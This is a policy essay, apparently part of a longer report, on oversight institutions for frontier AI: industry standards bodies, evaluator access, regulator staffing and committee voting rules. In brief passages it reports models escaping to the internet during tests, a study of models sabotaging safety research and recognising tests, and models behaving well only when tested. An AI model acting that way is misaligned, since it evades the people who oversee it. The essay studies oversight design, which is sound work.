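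The body would at first write its tests with the companies and later develop secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

In the first stage, the body would have less leverage than INPO had. Hassabis hopes the prestige of membership will attract companies, but a company that stayed out would keep its customers. In the second stage, the body would control access to the American market, which is the kind of power that makes FINRA effective. He doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory, or by when. The companies would have a reason to keep finding faults in the tests.

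Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that the leaders of the three main AI companies all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a body that could limit access to dangerous ones. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred an agency like the one that regulates aviation, while Sam Altman of OpenAI looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model.

Three days after Hassabis published, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. According to Claims Journal's version of the story, the plan's AI regulator would report to the SEC. President Trump had not yet seen the plan, and officials had not decided how to fund the regulator, what tests it would use or what the SEC would do. By September, Gadinis was describing a body that would report to a Treasury official.

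The SEC could make FINRA powerful because Congress had already given the SEC authority over brokers. It has no comparable authority over AI models. It can require a listed company to tell investors about risks, but it cannot use that power to keep a dangerous model off the market. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law before membership could be compulsory. The Treasury plan might still have had some force because it would have let Wall Street firms, which wanted to reduce the danger of cyberattacks, help set the standards. If large banks refused to buy models that had failed the tests, they could put pressure on developers much as the nuclear insurer did on power companies.

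### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The White House plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). On 14 September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". OpenAI confirmed the next day that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

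On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. 李's Chinese account of that story, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the White House had told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

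SAFA would turn the companies' existing safety promises into detailed standards, write rules for reporting incidents and certify outside auditors. The working group had not agreed whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members thought the Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, lacked the resources to do everything necessary, but nobody had settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

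The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He was a partner at the venture capital firm a16z and then a White House AI adviser until June 2026. Others under discussion for the top posts included Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. The group was considering Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano for science adviser. 李 cautions that the group had not contacted everyone on the list.

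Several of these people would bring political experience or technical skill, and a mix of Republicans and Democrats might help SAFA survive a change of government. But Christiano is a former trustee of Anthropic, and 李 lists him as a director of OpenAI's foundation. He knows the subject extremely well, which is also why the companies had already given him roles.

According to the latest reports, from late September, the organisation had no chief executive, no settled membership rules and no announced enforcement powers. The table compares it with the older bodies.

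| Body | Who takes part | Cost of refusing | Public supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Nearly all brokers, by law | A firm loses its business | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals |
| International accounting board | Listed companies wherever governments adopt its standards | A company cannot file valid accounts | Regulators approve the trustees |
| INPO | All American nuclear operators, by choice | A company loses its insurance and its peers' support | None over INPO, but a federal regulator can close plants |
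| Hassabis's plan, first stage | Volunteers | Some prestige | Federal oversight |
| Hassabis's plan, second stage | Every developer of a frontier model | The model cannot enter the American market | Federal oversight |
| Treasury plan | Undecided | Undecided | The SEC or a Treasury official |
| SAFA | Three founders, others undecided | Not announced | None |

INPO shows that a private body can achieve something without a public supervisor. As with INPO's members, one AI company's failure can hurt the others to some extent. After officials learned that Fable 5's safeguards had failed, they limited OpenAI's next release as well. But INPO's members also knew that a regulator could close their plants, and they could not operate without insurance. SAFA would need a substitute for at least one of these two pressures. Its founders could ask cloud providers, insurers or large customers to deal only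 with companies that meet its standards.

A state government could also give the standards legal force without waiting for Congress. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to Gadinis, the state registered inspectors in September, but they have no written standard to inspect against. If California adopted SAFA's standard for these inspections, a company could no longer escape it by leaving SAFA. The state would have to decide whether the standard was strict enough, and should probably keep the right to change it.

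SAFA also has to decide which companies its standards cover. 李 reports that the working group did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, though their models could qualify later. Their omission matters because nobody can recall model weights once they are published. Some people in the industry worry instead that SAFA will become a barrier to rivals who had no part in writing its rules. The founders could cause either problem by where they set the benchmark for a frontier model.

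### Can a body be independent of the companies that fund it?

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules but argues that companies which might gain from weak oversight cannot write them. It says developers have retreated from safety commitments over the past year.

A regulator's independence depends partly on how it collects its money. Early in 2001 the foundation behind the new international accounting board asked the energy company Enron for $500,000 over five years. According to an email that investigators later found, an Enron executive wanted to know whether paying would bring access to the people who ran the foundation. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal before it gave anything. In 2002 Congress gave the American accounting board a compulsory levy on listed companies, so it no longer had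 to ask them for donations. AI developers could pay a similar levy, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they use for training, so that no company could threaten to withhold its share before an important decision.

A levy does not stop developers from favouring lenient testers, but assigning the testers at random might. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire their own pollution auditors. In an experiment with 473 factories, Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid those auditors from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Pollution is also much easier to recheck than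 a model's ability to deceive.

A Council on Foreign Relations proposal would go further and separate the money by function. Only neutral funders would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies could pay for shared testing equipment. That seems sensible, because writing the definition of safety gives more influence than buying the computers. The standard-writers would still depend on philanthropists or Congress, and either could lose interest.

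### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their models could look like an agreement to restrict supply, even if its purpose were safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from a professional society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it might lead to cheap and dangerous structures. In 1982 the Court held a society of mechanical engineers liable after members of its boiler-safety committee, including one who worked for a manufacturer, used an official letter to suggest that a competitor's product was unsafe.

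These rulings still allow safety standards, which courts usually accept if the process is open, the standard has a good technical basis and companies remain free to make their own decisions. Publishing a test for biological danger would carry little legal risk, but an agreement to slow development, which Hassabis wants the body he proposes to be able to arrange, would carry much more.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 to let AI companies share information about threats without breaking antitrust law, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). An exemption that narrow would probably not cover a joint pause.

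Public supervision could solve much of the legal problem. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law did not apply to the fixed commissions that New York Stock Exchange brokers charged, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of reviewing them. But brokers had been fixing commissions in some form since 1792, at investors' expense. If Congress gave an AI body the same protection, the supervising agency would have to be willing to reject agreements that mainly benefited the companies.

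### The constitutional limits on private power

Public supervision also raises legal problems. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, asked in a 2026 paper whether a FINRA for AI could survive a constitutional challenge. His abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), gives serious reasons for delegating to private experts, namely that the government knows less than the companies and that its procedures are often too slow or arbitrary. But he warns that audited self-regulation has "recurring failure modes and constitutional barriers" that its supporters may overlook.

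The main barrier is a rule against giving government power to private parties. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a system in which coal producers proposed prices and a federal commission approved or rejected them. A private body can therefore help an agency regulate, as long as the agency keeps control.

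Courts have recently examined how much control an agency needs over a private regulator. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not lawfully expel a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. In 2022 another appeals court struck down a private authority's power to make rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission had too little control over them. Within weeks, Congress gave the commission the power to change the rules, and the same court later accepted the authority's rulemaking power. Appeals courts still disagreed about the authority's power to enforce its rules.

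An AI body would probably need a federal official to confirm any order that blocked a model, and in an emergency that official would have to act within hours. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could almost certainly dismiss that official. SAFA avoids this problem because the government has delegated no power to it. For the same reason, a company could reject SAFA's verdict and release the model the same day.

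## Access to evidence and technical staff

No law obliges AI companies to show SAFA any evidence. An expert body with strong powers and well-protected members can still approve something dangerous if it hasn't seen the relevant evidence.

A body may have access by right, because a law or treaty obliges others to give it evidence, or by permission, which a company can later withdraw. What the body does with its access also matters. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, distinguishes assessments that check how a developer ran its own tests from those that use independent methods. Checking the developer's work is cheaper and can expose bad reasoning, but it may miss a danger the developer never tested for.

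### How crash investigators use company experts

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It has a legal right to enter the site, take the wreckage, inspect records and decide how to test the parts, and it can subpoena witnesses and documents. Its investigation takes priority over those of other agencies unless the attorney general finds signs of a deliberate crime. It cannot write rules, fine a company or ground an aircraft.

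The board has only about 400 staff, who cannot know every engine and aircraft in detail, so it uses experts from the companies involved. Manufacturers, airlines and unions can send technical staff, but not lawyers or insurers, to work in groups led by the board's investigators. These outside experts help establish the facts, and their employers can submit their own proposed conclusions. The board's staff then write the analysis without them, and its members vote on the probable cause. Nobody can use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies one less reason to hide information.

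Boeing took part in this way after one of its 737s crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing all 132 people aboard. The company argued that the pilots might have caused the fatal movement of the rudder. After more than four years, the board concluded that a valve had most likely jammed and turned the rudder the opposite way from what the pilots intended. Regulators later ordered a redesign.

A committee with a right to evidence still cannot obtain records that nobody kept. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel and put it back without its bolts. Boeing could find no record of the work and had overwritten the security video. It gave the NTSB a full list of the relevant team's members only after the NTSB's chair complained to the Senate in March. Airliners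 must carry flight recorders so that investigators do not have to rely on people's memory or goodwill, and AI developers could likewise be required to keep logs of what their models did.

The transportation secretary must answer the board's recommendations to the department within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any. The board reports that recipients have adopted more than 80 per cent of its roughly 15,000 recommendations, but the board itself decides which responses are acceptable, and the figure does not reflect long delays. The board began urging railways to install automatic braking after a collision in Connecticut in 1969. Congress required it for many lines in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in 2020.

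No American body has a comparable right to investigate AI accidents. After Claude models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched its own records and found four incidents. It then signed an agreement with the model-testing organisation METR for an independent investigation with wide access to transcripts. However, Anthropic chose the investigator and negotiated what METR could see.

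### What atomic inspectors missed in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries that have renounced nuclear weapons are not secretly making them. Under the agreements in force in the 1980s, governments declared their nuclear material and the sites that held it. Inspectors then counted and measured the material at agreed points within those sites.

Iraq had such an agreement. Inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was spending billions of dollars on a weapons programme that used undeclared material, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The agency could demand a special inspection of an undeclared site, but had never done so and had little evidence to justify one.

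After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and defectors and foreign intelligence services told them where to look. Near Fallujah, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment. In September, Iraq held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they refused to give back documents about the weapons programme.

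The earlier inspectors had done the job governments gave them, which was to check a list that Iraq had written. Similarly, testers who examine only the finished models a company submits could miss a more capable model that it uses internally.

In 1997 the agency's member states agreed a model Additional Protocol, which changed the inspectors' task in several ways:

- Governments must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, relevant research and every building on a nuclear site.
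- Inspectors can check these places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already visiting.
- They can wipe surfaces and take soil or water samples to look for traces of undeclared work.
- A government can protect trade secrets, for example by covering equipment, but it must still let inspectors answer the question that brought them.

The agency's own samples had already proved useful in North Korea. In 1992, swabs from the Yongbyon nuclear site showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The next year, the agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the inspectors could not force access to the sites.

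More than 140 countries have brought the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol into force, but it binds only those that accept it. Iran applied it without ratifying it and stopped in February 2021. Even when inspectors have a legal right of access, that access depends on someone being willing to punish a country that refuses it.

### Government institutes and private testers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that AI faces less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. The outsiders who examine frontier models are government bodies and private evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science department, and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research work under contracts or informal agreements.

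| | UK AISI | US CAISI | Private evaluators | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Agreements with companies | Agreements, plus a voluntary federal system since June 2026 | Agreements with companies | An agreement with Anthropic |
| Time allowed | Agreed for each model | Agreed for each model | Often days or weeks | Eleven weeks |
| Depth | Unreleased models, with reasoning from some companies | Unreleased models and safeguards | Often little more than the model's answers | Internal data, interviews and a private risk report |
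| Freedom to publish | Publishes selected results | Publishes selected results | Varies, sometimes with company approval | Anthropic can redact, but METR can disclose that it did |

Evaluators' depth of access can vary between companies within one study. At AISI, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI laboratory, and whether the models could distinguish a test from real use. The researchers could read the full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, for three Claude models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. A tester who cannot read that reasoning may see a model behave well and not know that it had recognised the test. Apollo Research (2026) warned that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control.

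Time is another constraint. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days with its newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. AISI has considered doing most of its work on a similar "proxy" model that is ready earlier, but someone would then have to show that the two models are similar enough.

No law requires companies to give the institutes access, but a company may still find it hard to refuse. OpenAI cooperated with CAISI's tests of Sol two weeks after CAISI's parent department had restricted Anthropic's models. Companies can also benefit from cooperating. Anthropic credits the two institutes with materially improving the security of its systems. Testers need no permission to examine models with published weights, and CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models of this kind. In the EU, the Commission has a legal right to examine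 models, but its Scientific Panel must request documents through the AI Office.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. On 18 September more than 100 experts, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed a public letter on the terms that would make such evaluators credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five:

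1. AI companies do not own or govern the evaluators, do no other significant business with them and never make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, which can publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and release their evidence, after a time-limited process for removing a few kinds of sensitive information.
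4. Companies cannot retaliate against unflattering findings through lawsuits or lost funding.
5. Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk staff see, and can talk to employees in private.

One signatory, David Duvenaud, had led an evaluation team at Anthropic. He said that companies should not be "grading their own homework" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*).

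The companies had publicly promised evaluators editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that in private negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The two sides also discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work. Being observed by colleagues would intimidate employees who wanted to report a problem, and it would be hard to reconcile with the letter's condition on private conversations.

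Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that the six evaluators got company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk team. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto their findings. The company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays.

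METR's reviews of one Anthropic risk report, from August 2026, show how much access can matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the section on AI that speeds up AI research, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from that version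 that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

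The public still has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The evaluators could list what was missing, so readers at least know where the gaps are. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements while the science of measuring loss of control is so young. This is a strong reason to publish most of the evidence. For details that really would help competitors, a second evaluator or a government laboratory could check the conclusions in confidence.

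Other critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) objects that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The complaint about staff is supported by the size of the evaluation team, which was equivalent to two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. But the evaluators did publish a conclusion less reassuring than Anthropic's own.

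*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes many evaluation groups for sharing funders and staff with one another and with the industry. It traces the idea of embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. These inspectors are federal employees with a legal right to enter, so a plant's owner cannot make them leave. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also moves them after a few years to keep them from growing too close to the plant's staff. Even so, the inspectors at Davis-Besse missed the damage to the plant's reactor lid.

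A week after Anthropic's announcement, Evelyn Aswad, a co-chair of Meta's Oversight Board, raised a broader question in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026): whether the company's approach would create meaningful oversight. No one can answer that yet, because METR has not published a finding that would seriously hurt Anthropic, such as a conclusion that it should withdraw a model. Until that happens, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would keep giving METR access after such a finding.

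### California's independent verifiers

California may make this kind of access a legal requirement. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on AI oversight and named four advisers on the recommendations it calls for: Jason Goldman, a former White House digital chief, and the scholars Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists the proposals under consideration. One would require frontier companies to admit independent verifiers, who would assess the companies' evaluations and check that the companies follow their safety frameworks. Another would require an emergency shutoff for models. The state may also widen its definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control.

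The order also requires a state agency to speed up work under two measures, SB 813 and AB 1405. In their original versions, SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state.

If California required companies to admit verifiers, a company could no longer end the arrangement after a bad report. But the governor probably cannot impose this requirement without a new law, and some senators want Congress to override state AI laws. California would also have to decide who chooses the verifiers, because developers could pick lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies.

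### When most of the experts work for the companies

Giving outsiders access helps only if they understand what they see. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies building the models, according to a 2026 commentary in Fortune. A regulator may therefore have to choose between staff who know too little and staff with ties to the industry. Other regulators have tried several solutions to this problem.

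Higher pay helps agencies keep staff. The SEC lost about a third of its staff between 1998 and 2000, and in 2002 Congress let it match the salaries of banking regulators. Departures fell, though the end of the dot-com boom had also made private jobs scarcer. AISI has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British government but far below what leading AI companies pay senior researchers. Some people accept lower pay because they want to work on public safety, but an agency cannot assume it will find enough of them.

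Secondments, in which an employer lends staff for a fixed period, bring in people with current skills. Britain's Takeover Panel, which rules on company takeovers, borrows many of its staff from law firms, accountants and banks. This works less well for AI, because a researcher on loan from one developer would see a competitor's secrets. Reuters reported that companies were discussing a ban on evaluators working inside two laboratories at once, which would reduce the already limited supply of experts.

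A cooling-off period bars officials from joining the companies they oversaw for some time after they leave. This can matter because officials may take confidential information with them. In 2015, the accounting firm KPMG hired an inspector from the American audit regulator, and he brought confidential plans showing which KPMG audits the regulator would examine. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

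Research on how the prospect of such jobs affects officials is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and three colleagues found that SEC lawyers who left for private law firms had, if anything, been tougher while in office. One explanation is that lawyers impress future employers by winning cases, while examiners please applicants by granting patents. Evaluators who spend months inside one AI company probably have incentives more like the examiners'.

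AI changes so fast that a year away from frontier work is a big sacrifice, and an unpaid ban on joining AI companies after leaving a regulator would put off good candidates. For a year after leaving their jobs, senior American bank examiners may not join a bank whose examinations they led, but they may work elsewhere in the industry. An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule and pay former staff during the waiting period. Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some British staff while barring them from joining competitors for up to a year.

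An in-house laboratory lets a regulator depend less on what companies report. American regulators used to rely mostly on car makers' own emissions tests, with some laboratory checks. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the test and run cleanly only during it. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the models on ordinary roads and measured nitrogen oxides at 5 to 35 times the legal limit. California's air regulator confirmed the problem with its own staff and equipment. The state and federal regulators then refused to approve the next year's diesels until Volkswagen explained the results, and the company confessed in September 2015.

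An AI laboratory could do something similar by using a model through ordinary customer accounts and comparing its behaviour with that of the version supplied for testing. It would need its own computing budget. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, but it analysed much of the data with AI models that the company let it use for free.

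## Membership, conflicts of interest and voting rules

Once committee members have the evidence, they still have to judge it, and they may disagree. A regulator could save time by asking one very good expert instead. Whether a committee does better than that expert depends on who sits on it, how much its members rely on the same information, and how they vote.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved the first jury theorem, a result about how a group's accuracy depends on its size. As Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, it applies to a choice between two options, such as guilty or innocent, that a group makes by majority vote. It rests on two assumptions:

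- Competence: every member has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half.
- Independence: one member's mistake does not make another member's mistake more likely.

If both conditions hold, the majority in a group of three or more (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than any one member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

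Suppose nine experts decide by majority vote whether an AI model is safe to release, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of judging correctly. The probability that exactly k of them are right is C(9,k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ, where C(9,k) is the number of ways to pick k people from nine. Adding the results for k = 5 to k = 9 shows that the majority would be right about 90 per cent of the time. With three experts the figure is 78 per cent, and with twenty-one it is 97 per cent, so adding members helps less as the committee grows.

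By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less reliable than a single member when members are wrong more often than right. If each of the nine were right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority would be right 27 per cent of the time. Members could be wrong this often if a model had learned to behave well during tests, making the evidence misleading.

Independence is harder to achieve than competence, because experts on AI safety often read the same test results. If nine members are each right 70 per cent of the time and judge independently, their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that half the time they all rely on a single test that is right 70 per cent of the time. The committee's accuracy then falls to about 80 per cent (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70). Adding members helps little, since even a very large panel could not exceed 85 per cent. Dietrich and Spiekermann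 argue in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that independence and competence are fundamentally in tension. Good shared evidence makes each member more accurate, but it also leads members to make the same mistakes. A committee can reduce the problem by ordering different kinds of tests from different teams.

### How many votes approval should need

A simple majority rule guards equally against approving a dangerous model and refusing a safe one. If a committee has nine members who judge independently and are each right 70 per cent of the time, it will approve about 10 per cent of dangerous models and refuse about 10 per cent of safe ones. Requiring seven votes for approval lets any three members block a model. The committee would then approve about 0.4 per cent of dangerous models and refuse about 54 per cent of safe ones.

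| | Five votes to approve | Seven votes to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models approved, independent members | 10% | 0.4% |
| Safe models refused, independent members | 10% | 54% |
| Dangerous models approved, shared test half the time | 20% | 15% |
| Safe models refused, shared test half the time | 20% | 42% |

The choice between these rules depends on how the harm of approving a dangerous model compares with the harm of refusing a safe one. If one model in forty is dangerous, requiring seven votes for approval instead of five is worthwhile only if a wrongful approval does at least 180 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That may well be true of a model that could help cause a pandemic, but probably not of one whose worst likely effect is a wave of online fraud. The choice is therefore partly political, and a legislature has a better claim to make it than the experts do.

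The lower half of the table shows that a supermajority rule is not a safeguard when all members rely on the same flawed test. They all vote the same way, so requiring seven votes, or even nine, does not prevent a wrong decision.

Members may also change how they vote when the rule changes. If approval takes seven of nine votes, one member's vote matters only when exactly six of the other eight vote to approve. Those six votes would be good evidence of safety, so a member with mild doubts might reasonably vote yes. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that, because of this reasoning, requiring a unanimous verdict can lead juries to convict more innocent people than majority voting would.

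Members also bring their own views about whether it is worse to recommend a bad drug or reject a good one. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) used transcripts from 2007 to 2020 to estimate how often fifteen FDA advisory committees reached the right recommendation. Seven did so more than 80 per cent of the time and four less than half the time. Those four were extremely good at avoiding one of the two mistakes and poor at avoiding the other. They differed from the other committees almost entirely because of their members' preferences, not because they had worse information. These figures depend on a model of how members learn and vote, since nobody has a complete list of which drugs the FDA should have approved.

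### Experiments on groups and individuals

Economists have also compared groups and individuals on problems with a known answer. *Are two heads better than one?* (2005) describes two such experiments, which Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, and John Morgan ran with Princeton students. The students worked alone in some rounds and in groups of five in others.

In one experiment, a computer drew balls from an imaginary urn that began with equal numbers of red and blue. At some point the mix changed to 70 per cent of one colour, and the students had to judge when this had happened and which colour had become more common. They lost points by waiting for more draws. In the other experiment, the students set interest rates for a simulated economy, trying to keep inflation and unemployment near their targets after a disturbance whose timing they did not know.

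Groups scored roughly 3 to 4 per cent higher than individuals. Blinder and Morgan were surprised that the margin was almost exactly the same in both experiments, and that it made practically no difference whether groups decided by majority or had to be unanimous. Groups also needed no more draws or months of economic data than individuals before acting, which was how the experiments measured speed, rather than by minutes of discussion. The groups' scores did not match what their average, median or best member would have achieved, so the discussion seems to have mattered.

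Clare Lombardelli and two colleagues at the Bank of England repeated the interest-rate game with students at the London School of Economics. *Committees versus individuals* attributes part of the committees' advantage over individuals to majority voting, which cancels out individual errors. Another significant part came from members sharing information and watching each other vote. Blinder and Morgan later compared groups of four with groups of eight in *Leadership in Groups*. The larger groups did very slightly better, and groups with an appointed leader did no better than groups without one.

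These results favour small committees, which are also easier to convene in an emergency. But the gain was modest, and the students all had the same information and the same goal. Members of an AI committee would have different specialities, so they would have more to learn from one another. They might also have careers, shares or public positions to protect.

### Voting one at a time or all at once

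FDA advisers used to vote aloud in turn, each explaining their vote before the next person spoke. In 1999, a committee considered Vioxx, a painkiller that left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The member the chair called on first said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

Voting in turn can lead to herding, in which people follow earlier votes instead of their own assessment. Suppose the first two of nine members vote to approve. The third has doubts but approves as well, because two favourable opinions outweigh one unfavourable one. Everyone afterwards can reason the same way, and the committee ends up relying on two people. If all nine members vote on their own view until one side leads by two votes and then join that side, they reach the right answer about 84 per cent of the time instead of 90.

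In August 2007 the FDA switched its expert panels from voting in turn to voting simultaneously by electronic ballot, with explanations afterwards. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change and 10,466 individual votes from 1996 to 2014 to estimate how much herding there had been. Panels were unanimous in 48 per cent of votes when members voted in turn, compared with 29 per cent when they voted simultaneously. Newham and Midjord estimated that around half the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that about 9 per cent of votes cast in turn went against the member's own assessment for this reason. The second figure is much lower because most members agreed with their colleagues anyway.

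Temporary members, whom the FDA invites for a particular meeting, were more willing to follow others than standing members were (55 per cent compared with 38). This matters for AI committees, which would often need to bring in a specialist for one model. Newham and Midjord also estimated that a member's private assessment was wrong about 20 per cent of the time, a somewhat lower error rate than that of the nine hypothetical experts above.

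*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* gives a different explanation for the fall in unanimity. It uses software to measure the breadth of discussion in 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. After the switch, members asked each other more questions, shared the speaking time more equally and had broader discussions. This added breadth accounted for about half of the fall in unanimous votes, and the remaining effect of the voting method was too small to distinguish from chance. The paper proposes that members who can no longer learn from earlier votes have to find out what their colleagues think before voting.

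Recommendations also seem to have improved. Among drugs that the advisers supported and the FDA approved without a boxed warning (its most prominent safety warning), 14 of the 43 reviewed under the old system later received one, compared with 6 of the 68 reviewed under the new system. Withdrawals fell from 6 of 70 drugs to 5 of 145, though that difference could be chance. The committees recommended about the same share of drugs as before, so they did not become more cautious overall. However, every committee changed its method on the same day, so there is no comparison group, and Congress tightened the rules on conflicts of interest at about the same time.

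Simultaneous voting is easy to implement, and the evidence for it is good enough that an AI committee should adopt it. However, it does not remove the influence of speaking order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on heart devices and found that members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. A chair could vary the speaking order or ask members to write down a provisional view before the discussion starts.

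### Financial ties and votes

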